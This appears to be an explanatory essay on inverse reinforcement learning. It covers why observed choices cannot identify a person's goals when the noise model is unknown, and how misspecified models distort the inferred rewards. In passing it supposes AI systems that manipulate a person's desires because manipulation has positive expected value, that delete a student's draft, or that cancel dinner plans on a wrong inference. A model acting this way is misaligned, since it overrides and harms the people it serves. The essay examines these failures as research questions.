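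In the last row, the café bus carries the person straight to work half the time. Someone who likes the coffee should now take the direct bus, while someone who loves the ride and hates the café has even more reason to take the café bus. The discount factor hasn't changed, and potential shaping alone would be harmless here. If the system added the extra 18 only when the person reached the café, the café bus would be worth 3.8 under both of these reward functions. But the café bus had always reached the café before, so nobody could tell from the person's choices whether the 18 belonged to the ride or to the arrival.

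Skalse and Abate also describe two reward functions that become exact opposites when the environment changes. An agent moves around a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip the same way. A simple reward function gives 1 for any move that ends farther right and −1 for any that ends farther left. A stranger one might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down, so no behavior on the slippery grid can distinguish them. If the grid stops being slippery, a step right gets the highest reward under the simple function, and a step left does under the strange one.

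Their theorems show that such cases always exist. If the new environment changes how actions lead to new states, even slightly and in a single state, then the reward functions that fit any given behavior include pairs that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, unless the person's actions never affect which state comes next.

This result describes the worst case, so an IRL method won't necessarily choose the strange reward function. Most people would guess that someone who takes the café bus likes coffee. Skalse and Abate discuss giving the method a similar preference for simple reward functions, which can help if the person's true reward is probably simple too. Since the behavior fits either explanation, the method's guess then depends on what its designers already believe about people.

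Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward functions fitting the observed behavior can call for different policies in a new setting. They conclude that, without further information, a designer needs a criterion for choosing a policy, and they propose a kind of average. Averaging may avoid the most extreme guesses, but the designer still won't know whether this particular person likes the coffee.

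### Watching the person in several environments

To settle the matter, the observer needs mornings that differ from the ones already on record. Suppose the observer also watches the person when everyone knows that the café bus skips the café half the time. If the person likes the coffee, they now take that bus on 23% of mornings, but if they love the bus, they still take it almost every time. In the 23% case, the observer can also calculate the value of the café. The advantage of the café bus fell from 0.6 to −1.2 when the chance of reaching the café fell by half, so 0.9 × 0.5 times the café's value must be 1.8, and the value is 4.

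Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the whole reward function, up to a constant added to every reward. The reward function must be the same in both, and the environments must differ enough in their discount factors or in the effects of actions. The bus example doesn't quite meet these conditions. The person never returns home during the trip, so adding the same amount to the rewards for both buses doesn't change their choices, and the observer learns only that the café bus ride is worth 3 less than the direct one.

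The two environments also have to differ enough to give a precise estimate. If the café bus skipped the café only 1% of the time, its advantage would fall by 0.036, and an error of 0.009 in measuring that change would shift the estimated value of the café by 1. Measuring even one of the two advantages that precisely would take more than 50,000 mornings.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. If the person knows they will be called away as soon as they get off the bus, only the rides matter, and the café bus is worse by 3. Comparing this with its usual advantage of 0.6 again gives a value of 4 for the café. Cao and colleagues show that the way a person's behavior changes as a known end approaches can determine the reward function up to a constant, if the person can move between states freely enough and their reward doesn't change over time.

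Observing additional people helps in the same way. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing one expert leaves one unknown number for every state, while observing experts in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. A hundred experts with the same reward and the same noise in one environment would all have the same policy, so they would reveal no more than one of them does. The method also assumes that the experts want the same thing, which may be reasonable for delivery drivers working for one company but is a poor assumption when the purpose is to find out what one particular person wants.

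Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a system that works for one person on a series of different tasks. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. Each new task can expose a difference between reward functions that earlier tasks could not, but the system often discovers the difference by making a mistake, which is much less acceptable for an irreversible decision than for a choice of bus.

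### The imitator needs no reward

The ambiguity does not affect an imitator in states where it has data. Cao and colleagues note that counting choices gives the right frequencies in the long run for every state the person keeps visiting. An imitator of the person in the bus example takes the café bus on 64.6% of mornings, whether the person chooses it for the coffee or for the ride.

When the bus starts skipping the café, the imitator has no data from such mornings. It may keep choosing that bus as often as before, while the person who likes coffee cuts back to taking it 23% of the time. The imitator's designers can correct it by recording what the person does on the new mornings, without working out why the person changed buses.

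## What choices cannot reveal when the person's errors are unknown

The bus and breakfast calculations all assumed a formula for how the person makes mistakes. Nobody has such a formula for a real person, so a goal inferrer has to work out both the person's goals and errors from the same behavior, and it can always explain an action by changing either one.

### The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 post, Christiano isolated this difficulty by supposing that a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Further observation would add nothing, because the table already covers every situation. Christiano nevertheless considers the problem wide open, and thinks it would be very hard even for an imaginary person making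 fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

His argument has four steps:

1. A perfectly accurate model of a person's behavior tells a system what the person would do. A system that acts on this model is an imitator and does no better than the person.
2. To do better, the system must sometimes act differently from the person. A model of the person's mistakes determines when, because it separates the behavior to keep from the behavior to discard.
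3. Engineers normally choose the model that predicts best, but predictive accuracy gives no guidance about which behavior was a mistake.
4. Something other than predictive accuracy must therefore select the model of mistakes.

Suppose someone usually drinks tea but has coffee one morning in five. They might always want tea and sometimes choose coffee by mistake, or they might like variety. Both explanations fit the same record of choices, but serving them tea every day is justified only if the coffee was a mistake.

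Christiano doubts that experts could write down the right model of human mistakes. Existing models mostly add random noise to otherwise sensible choices, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. If we ask what the brain optimizes, the most principled answer may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's goals. He expects a full account of human error to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behavior. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question of which model is right was badly defined.

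The argument applies to systems meant to outperform people at complicated tasks. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behavior reveals little about a person's goals when their errors could be anything. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner is the most general form of noise model and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

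Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. And for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. They call the proof trivial. The first part uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy, and the second part follows from the definition. Even a complete record of behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could not have produced that behavior.

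Suppose a person makes tea every morning and never makes coffee. The table gives three compatible explanations.

| | Rational, likes tea | Anti-rational, dislikes tea | Fixed habit, wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person chooses | Takes the option with the highest reward | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Makes tea regardless of the rewards |
| Reward for tea | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
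| What the person does | Tea every morning | Tea every morning | Tea every morning |
| What a goal inferrer serves | Tea | Coffee | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same three explanations for any policy and call them degenerate. In the rational version, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. This seems plausible when someone makes tea, but it also implies that people who lock themselves out of the house wanted to. A goal inferrer that accepted this version would imitate the person exactly. If it accepted the anti-rational version, it would avoid whatever the person does. The fixed-habit version would give it no reason to prefer any action.

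Noisy behavior has the same problem. For the person who picks tea 80% of the time, Boltzmann rationality requires β(rA − rB) = 1.39. If β can be negative, one solution is β = −1 with a reward 1.39 higher for coffee than for tea. Under this solution, the person prefers coffee but usually picks tea.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. In the previous section, a change to the café bus showed whether the person liked the coffee or the ride, but only because the observer knew the noise model and it stayed the same. An unrestricted planner can respond differently to each environment, so it can fit any new observation.

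Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly a goal inferrer could do. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total the system gets. Whatever policy π the system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The bound comes from work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. For any reward function R, a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R. Since the person's behavior cannot rule out either R or −R, any policy could have a regret of at least half that gap.

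For example, let the rewards for tea and coffee lie between −1 and 1. A system that always serves the same drink risks the largest possible regret, 2 per morning, because the person may value that drink at −1 and the other at 1. Tossing a coin each morning reduces the worst-case average regret to 1, and no policy can do better. This bound applies only to the worst case, so a system can do better on average if there is good reason to think some reward functions are more likely than others.

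### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three degenerate pairs is close to this minimum because it needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, such as "give a reward of 1 for the action the policy would take". Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. Every sensible explanation of a person therefore has an opposite of about the same complexity,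 in which the person wants the reverse but also plans in reverse, and so behaves in exactly the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious each one was. For anchoring bias, in which people offer more for a product after seeing an unrelated high number, it must include how strongly the bias affects a particular person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

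This part of the argument is a conjecture. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the submitted version assumed the conjecture without justification. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing. The reviewer also saw little novelty in the regret bound and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

The same reviewer worried about how large the "few more lines" might be. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the sensible explanation were only slightly more complex than the policy, the extra code could rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's answer depends on how much detail about human error the sensible explanation must contain. Extra code cannot reliably rule out the pair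 with reversed signs, because reversing the signs twice restores the original. If reversing them once adds code, reversing them again removes it, and the true explanation could be either the longer or the shorter one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even when the measure includes running time as well as program length. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors the fixed habit, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favors the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it doesn't exclude a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

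*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the paper, explains why this matters more for goals than for physics. An engineer could safely use a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, because the two theories make the same predictions. But two reward functions that predict the same behavior can lead to very different results when an AI system maximizes them. In an example from a comment on the post, one explanation treats a person's coffee drinking as a mistake, while another treats not taking heroin as the mistake, because a person who tried heroin would then act as if they wanted it.

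A reader objected that someone competently pursuing good outcomes still seems simpler than someone pursuing bad outcomes and reliably failing. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation of the person, not a fact about the world. Evolution gave people a capacity for empathy, which makes one interpretation easy to apply and useful for predicting what other people will do. The same interpretation would be more complex for a system without that capacity. This reply doesn't rule out an AI system acquiring the capacity, for instance by learning from people's descriptions of each other, but the system would then rely on human judgments as well as observed choices.

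### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Armstrong defines a normative assumption as anything that favors one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. Behavior cannot confirm such an assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, he concludes that these assumptions help define a person's reward and are not just a way of finding it.

His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, the person values the sword more. They could still be anti-rational, because they might want to hide their love of swords and be so bad at lying that they tell the truth. If the person also tries to get the sword whenever they can, an anti-rational explanation needs a separate failure for each kind of action, so a preference for simplicity begins to count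 against it. But expressions of regret are sometimes untruthful, as are expressions of happiness, for example when someone thanks a relative for an unwanted present. An exact account of when to trust them would be complicated, which brings back much of the original problem.

People agree about many mistakes, so a designer could use their shared judgments. A second *Normative assumptions* post compares three reasons a buyer might offer a seller more money. The buyer has just seen an unrelated high number, the seller has complimented the buyer, or the compliment and the purchase will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. These judgments depend on what people think someone could reasonably care about.

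Logical consistency cannot replace this judgment. Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem attractive but together leave the person with what they started with and less money. A comment on Armstrong's post points out that the person might enjoy the trades. Most people would reject that explanation because they don't believe anyone values trading their way back to where they started, and that belief is a normative assumption.

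Shared judgments can therefore identify uncontroversial mistakes, but they can't settle cases where people disagree. Horter and colleagues' method of lowering β for judgments that look biased relies on a similar assumption about what counts as a mistake, which comes from the language model that labels judgments as biased.

An assumption of this kind is also needed to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A complete table of behavior includes what the person would do after being deceived or coerced. If manipulative advertising makes someone buy a product, the purchase is compatible with their now wanting it, but also with the advertising having overridden their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that manipulation can have positive expected value for a system even if the system assigns a low probability to the first explanation, provided the new desires are easy to satisfy and satisfying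 them sets back the old ones only slightly.

Examining how a person makes decisions might provide evidence about their goals that their choices don't. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is low, she wants Bob to win. Telling the two apart requires knowing which part of the procedure, or of a real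 brain, represents her chance of winning.

### Asking the person

People's statements about what they want can be wrong, because people lie, forget and misunderstand themselves. Armstrong notes in the second post that a database of statements labeled as lies or truths would only add more human answers. Using stated preferences means assuming that some answers are reliable in some circumstances, and the accuracy of the inferred goals depends on that assumption.

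Inferring someone's goals from their answers requires a noise model even when the answers are sincere. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied people comparing short clips of a vehicle in a game. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves away and collects three coins, for a total of 0. In the other it makes three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3.

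Two people with the same reward function can give opposite answers about which clip is better. Someone who compares the points earned in each clip will prefer the first, while someone who compares the quality of the decisions will prefer the second, because going straight to the goal earns 40 points overall and the detour earns only 37. The difference is 3 points in both comparisons, so under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, each person gives their usual answer 95% of the time.

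Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model that a system assumes. People closely followed either standard for comparing clips when the researchers showed them the relevant figures or trained them to use that standard. Showing the figures requires already knowing the reward function, so that method is a proof of concept. Training is more practical, but in a follow-up experiment it did not carry over to a new domain, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some standards and settings. These methods assume that people can change how they compare clips without changing what they want, and they reduce one known source of error.

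### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can learn a person's biases instead of having its designers specify them. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so the student can write it again.

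Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that learning a person's biases still requires assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because maximizing a reward produces the same behavior in every environment as minimizing its negative, so they try two additional assumptions.

In Algorithm 1, the designers know what the person wants in some tasks. The system trains a neural network to reproduce the person's planning in those tasks, then searches for the rewards that explain the person's behavior in the other tasks. In Algorithm 2, the designers don't know any of the rewards but assume the person is close to optimal. The system first trains the network to plan optimally, then adjusts both the network and the rewards to fit the person's behavior.

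The experiment simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned optimally and five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or being overconfident that moves would go as intended. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. The algorithms received 8,000 policies from each of the 12, and Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them.

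Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward a system would earn by planning optimally for the inferred goals. On average, Algorithm 1 earned 89.5% of the maximum and Algorithm 2 earned 86.4%. The same network earned 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when it assumed optimal behavior, so learning the biases helped. But the network was an imperfect planner. For the simulated person who was optimal, Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%, while an exact planner that assumed optimal behavior earned 98.1%. The exact planner also beat both algorithms on all five biased people without noise, even though its assumption was wrong for them. It did much worse on most of the noisy ones, so its advantage depended on the assumption being nearly right.

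Another result directly supports Christiano's argument. Shah and colleagues ran a version of Algorithm 2 without first training the network to plan optimally. For the optimal person, this version predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the original. But the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5% for the original, so it predicted behavior better while learning almost nothing useful about what the person wanted.

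Algorithm 1 benefits from the fact that designers sometimes do know the person's goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With reasonable restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, researchers can infer those beliefs from the player's choices. Using the result in other tasks requires assuming that the person makes the same errors there. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

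A less ambitious approach is to learn only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that fitting β to human data improved reward inference even for people with systematic biases. But choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, so learning β separately requires outside knowledge of the reward's scale and the assumption that β is positive.

### Assuming less about the errors

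In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that designers can state an upper limit on how much less reward each demonstrator gets than the best policy would. They make no assumption about how mistakes arise. Their method keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within their limit.

In the earlier example, a person makes tea every morning, and their rewards for tea and coffee are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the limit on the shortfall is 0.1, the reward for coffee can exceed the reward for tea by at most 0.1. This excludes a strong preference for coffee, but it allows rewards of 0.45 for tea and 0.55 for coffee, or equal rewards for both. The limit also has to be correct. A person who wants only tea but picks it 80% of the time has a shortfall of 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 would exclude their true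 reward function.

Adding demonstrators can exclude more reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that, if every limit is correct, the method can approach the set of reward functions that make the truly best policy optimal. This holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as their behavior rules out enough of the wrong reward functions. A reward function that gives everything the same value always remains, because every policy is optimal under it. To avoid choosing it, they select the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy presumed to be much worse.

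Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The truly best policy's shortfall, measured by the inferred reward, fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a method based on maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The demonstrators wanted the same thing but knew different shortcuts, so each could supply information the others lacked. A record of one person is more likely to contain the same gap in knowledge throughout. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that designers may not know the limits and would then have to tune them.

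In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. In their weaker model, the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the best kind of film is the one the viewer chose last. In the simplest case, with one repeated choice, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's total shortfall.

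Maximizing this inferred reward just means copying the viewer's latest choice. The reward doesn't show how much the viewer likes the other films, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn this from such a viewer. Someone who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them.

In the stronger model, the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of each film's value that become accurate over time. If the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, they can eventually infer every film's value from how often the viewer chooses it. But this result again assumes a known noise model, though it allows for early errors. Neither model covers errors that experience doesn't correct, such as those of a student who always underestimates how long assignments will take and never learns to start earlier.

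## How a wrong noise model distorts the inferred goal

A person can eat a snack now or wait three steps for a meal. The snack is worth 4 to them and the meal 10, but eating the snack means missing the meal. Like many people, they give much less weight to rewards that aren't immediate. Hyperbolic discounting, a common psychological model of this tendency, puts the present value of a reward r that is d steps away at

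V = r/(1 + d).

When the snack is in front of them, it is worth 4 and the meal is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so they eat the snack. Five steps earlier, the snack was worth 4/6 = 0.67 and the meal was worth 10/9 = 1.11, so they planned to wait for the meal. The preference flips one step before the snack arrives, when both are worth 2.

Suppose the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to these discounted values. They then eat the snack 82% of the time when it is in front of them. A goal inferrer that has the right β but leaves discounting out of its noise model will infer that the snack's reward is 1.5 higher than the meal's, or 11.5 if the meal's is 10.

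The person's plans are only weak evidence against this, because distant rewards have little effect on their choices. When choosing five steps ahead, they pick the meal just 61% of the time. If half the recorded choices are made in advance and half on the spot, 60% are for the snack, and the goal inferrer still rates the snack 0.42 higher than the meal. A system acting on this estimate would fill the cupboard with snacks and cancel the dinner reservations, leaving the person with a reward of 4 each time instead of 10. An imitator would eat too many snacks, as the person does, but would keep making the reservations.

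With the correct noise model, the same record gives the correct rewards. If s is the snack's reward and m the meal's, the two frequencies imply that s − m/4 = 1.5 and m/9 − s/6 = 0.44, so s = 4 and m = 10.

The exponential discounting used in the bus example cannot explain the person's behavior. A discount factor of 0.7 makes the snack worth more than the meal (4 against 3.43), but it does so at every distance, so the person would never have planned to wait. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. A goal inferrer that assumes exponential discounting must therefore treat either the plan to wait or the choice of the snack as random error.

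### Temptation, false beliefs and long-term plans

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a goal inferrer that allows for temptation. It models a planner who discounts a reward at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. The planner can be Naive and expect its present preferences to last, or Sophisticated and foresee that it will be tempted.

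In one example, two people prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. The Naive person takes the shortest route to the café, but goes into the donut shop on the way. The Sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. Simply preferring donuts doesn't explain the Naive person's path, because another branch of the same shop is closer to the start.

The program weighs every combination of tastes, beliefs, planning type, impatience and random error by how well it explains the observed path. In one test, a person ate twice at the donut shop and once, after taking a longer route, at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. The standard model, which leaves out temptation, inferred a preference for donuts from the number of visits and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three paths, 54% judged that the person preferred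 the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to even odds, which seems reasonable after three observations.

The person may instead have taken the detour to reach a noodle shop without knowing it was closed that day. When Evans and colleagues gave participants no background about the person, the participants offered false beliefs as an explanation more often than temptation, and the program ranked the two in the same order.

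Steinhardt and Evans collected further cases in a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to have wanted a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. If a system's model wrongly includes an action that the person could not have taken, the system may infer that they place a high value on not taking it.

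Their main simulation concerns a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 on any day, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a goal-inference model that assumes optimal behavior plus random noise assigns a very high probability to the reward being too small to justify the work. When the person finally finishes the task, the model attributes all nine days mostly to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the reward being too small.

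The mistake matters most for goals that take a long time to reach. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but small errors about how the person pursues it might bring its accuracy below 99%. An engineer who chose the more accurate model would then choose the wrong one. Detailed records of how the person works might reveal the real goal, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this is reliable. They point out that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to expect the opposite.

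### Which errors each noise model tolerates

Nobody expects a noise model to be exactly right, so designers need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They call a noise model robust to a particular kind of error if every reward function it could infer from the person's behavior is equivalent to the true one. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires the inferred and true rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

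| Assumed noise model | Identifies the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The person is optimal and takes every best action | Only in trivial cases |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's most frequent actions are the best ones, and no action is ruled out | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The person fits the model, with any α |

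Designers who only need to know which option is best can thus tolerate some errors in the Boltzmann model. Suppose someone has tea on 70% of mornings, coffee on 20% and juice on 10%, but likes juice better than coffee and seldom has it because it is on a high shelf. A system using the Boltzmann model will wrongly infer that they prefer coffee to juice. It will still correctly serve tea, but if the tea runs out, it will mistakenly serve coffee. For the snack eater, the model gets even the best option wrong, because the snack is both their most frequent choice and the worse one.

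Under all three models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to new situations can distort the inferred goal. In the bus example, the person's discount factor was 0.9 and the café bus had an advantage of 0.6. Suppose the designers assume a discount factor of 0.99. The behavior then fits a reward function that assigns −10 to the ride on the café bus and 15.76 to the time in the café, because −10 + 0.99 × 15.76 = 5.6, compared with 5 for the direct bus. At the person's real discount factor, these rewards make the café bus worth only 4.18, so the direct bus is the better choice under the inferred goal.

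Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In an earlier paper, from 2023, they had written that it presumably would. The proof measures the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for functions that rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the resulting error can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 or exceed it, and two functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated.

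These worst cases can involve strange rewards. If the designers assume a discount factor of 0.901 when the true value is 0.9, the reversal in the bus example requires time in the café to be worth more than 600 and the ride to be almost as bad as the café is good. A small error is less of a concern if the designers can rule out such rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem entirely. For example, if only one event in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

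The longer paper also considers errors in the observed behavior. Under the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, a tiny change in how often a person takes each action can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, if someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee chooses tea 50.1% of the time but the record shows 49.9%, the inferred goal will favor coffee. The proof relies on people like this, whose rewards are all close to zero, and Skalse and Abate consider them unlikely. Such mistakes may also do the person very little harm, since the distance measure ignores how strong their preferences are.

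### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues proved two seemingly contradictory results about small errors. In their setting, a few unknown numbers determine the reward function, and the goal inferrer picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between these values and the true ones.

The negative result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed noise model and any record of behavior. In each case, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and under every reward function, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample in the usual sense.

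In one example, a person makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. Their reward depends on a parameter θ: they prefer low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The goal inferrer assumes Boltzmann rationality. The real person follows the same rule, except that when θ is close to 0, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny region at the top of the range. If the only recorded choice falls in that region, the goal inferrer concludes that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0, which is the largest possible error.

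If that region is half a trillionth wide, the person chooses a number in it only about 3 times in 10,000. The KL divergence between the person and the model is then about 0.006 nats. An action in the region counts as the most likely because the probability is concentrated there, but a typical record wouldn't contain such an action.

The positive result excludes people like this by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly speaking, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Under this assumption, if c measures the strength of the curvature,

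average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person‖model).

Suppose the tea drinker values tea at 1.39 more than coffee. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts tea on 80% of mornings, but the person makes it on only 75%. The goal inferrer estimates the difference in reward as ln 3, or 1.10, which gives a squared error of 0.083. The KL divergence is 0.0074 nats. If the difference in reward can't exceed 1.39 in either direction, c is 0.16 and the bound is 0.092, just above the actual error.

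The two results are compatible partly because the billion-fold exception violates the concavity assumption. The negative result also constructs a person to fit a fixed record, whereas the positive result averages over all the records a given person might produce. A rare record can mislead the goal inferrer badly, but it contributes little to that average.

The concavity assumption can fail for ordinary behavior too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up supports both high and low values. The bound can also be too loose to help. If the possible difference between tea and coffee ranges up to 7, c falls to about 0.0009 and the bound becomes roughly 175 times weaker. At a difference of 7, the person makes tea 99.9% of the time, so a slight change in how often they make coffee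 has a large effect on the estimate.

Hong and colleagues extend their bound to people who discount the future more steeply than the model assumes. The bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because it assumes that only one setting of the parameters fits the person's behavior, which excludes the large, canceling rewards in the bus example. But the guarantee is weak. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the formula limits the KL divergence to 500 nats, which rules out almost nothing.

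The simulations gave much better results than the formula guarantees. On three grids, simulated people could head for a goal worth 3 or stop early at a waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated that chance, and others were too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the person's behavior was close to the model's predictions.

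Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The goal inferrer had to locate the pad from the player's actions. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect play could be wrong about where they were trying to land. The researchers trained an imitator on all 10 people's games, then made a series of noise models by blending it with a near-perfect player in different proportions. The goal inferrer located the pad more accurately as the noise model got closer to the imitator.

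This is encouraging, but the test used the imitator in place of people, and the same imitator was the noise model that the blends approached. The unknown goal was a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer for every game, which nobody knows for what a person wants from life.

### When a known bias helps

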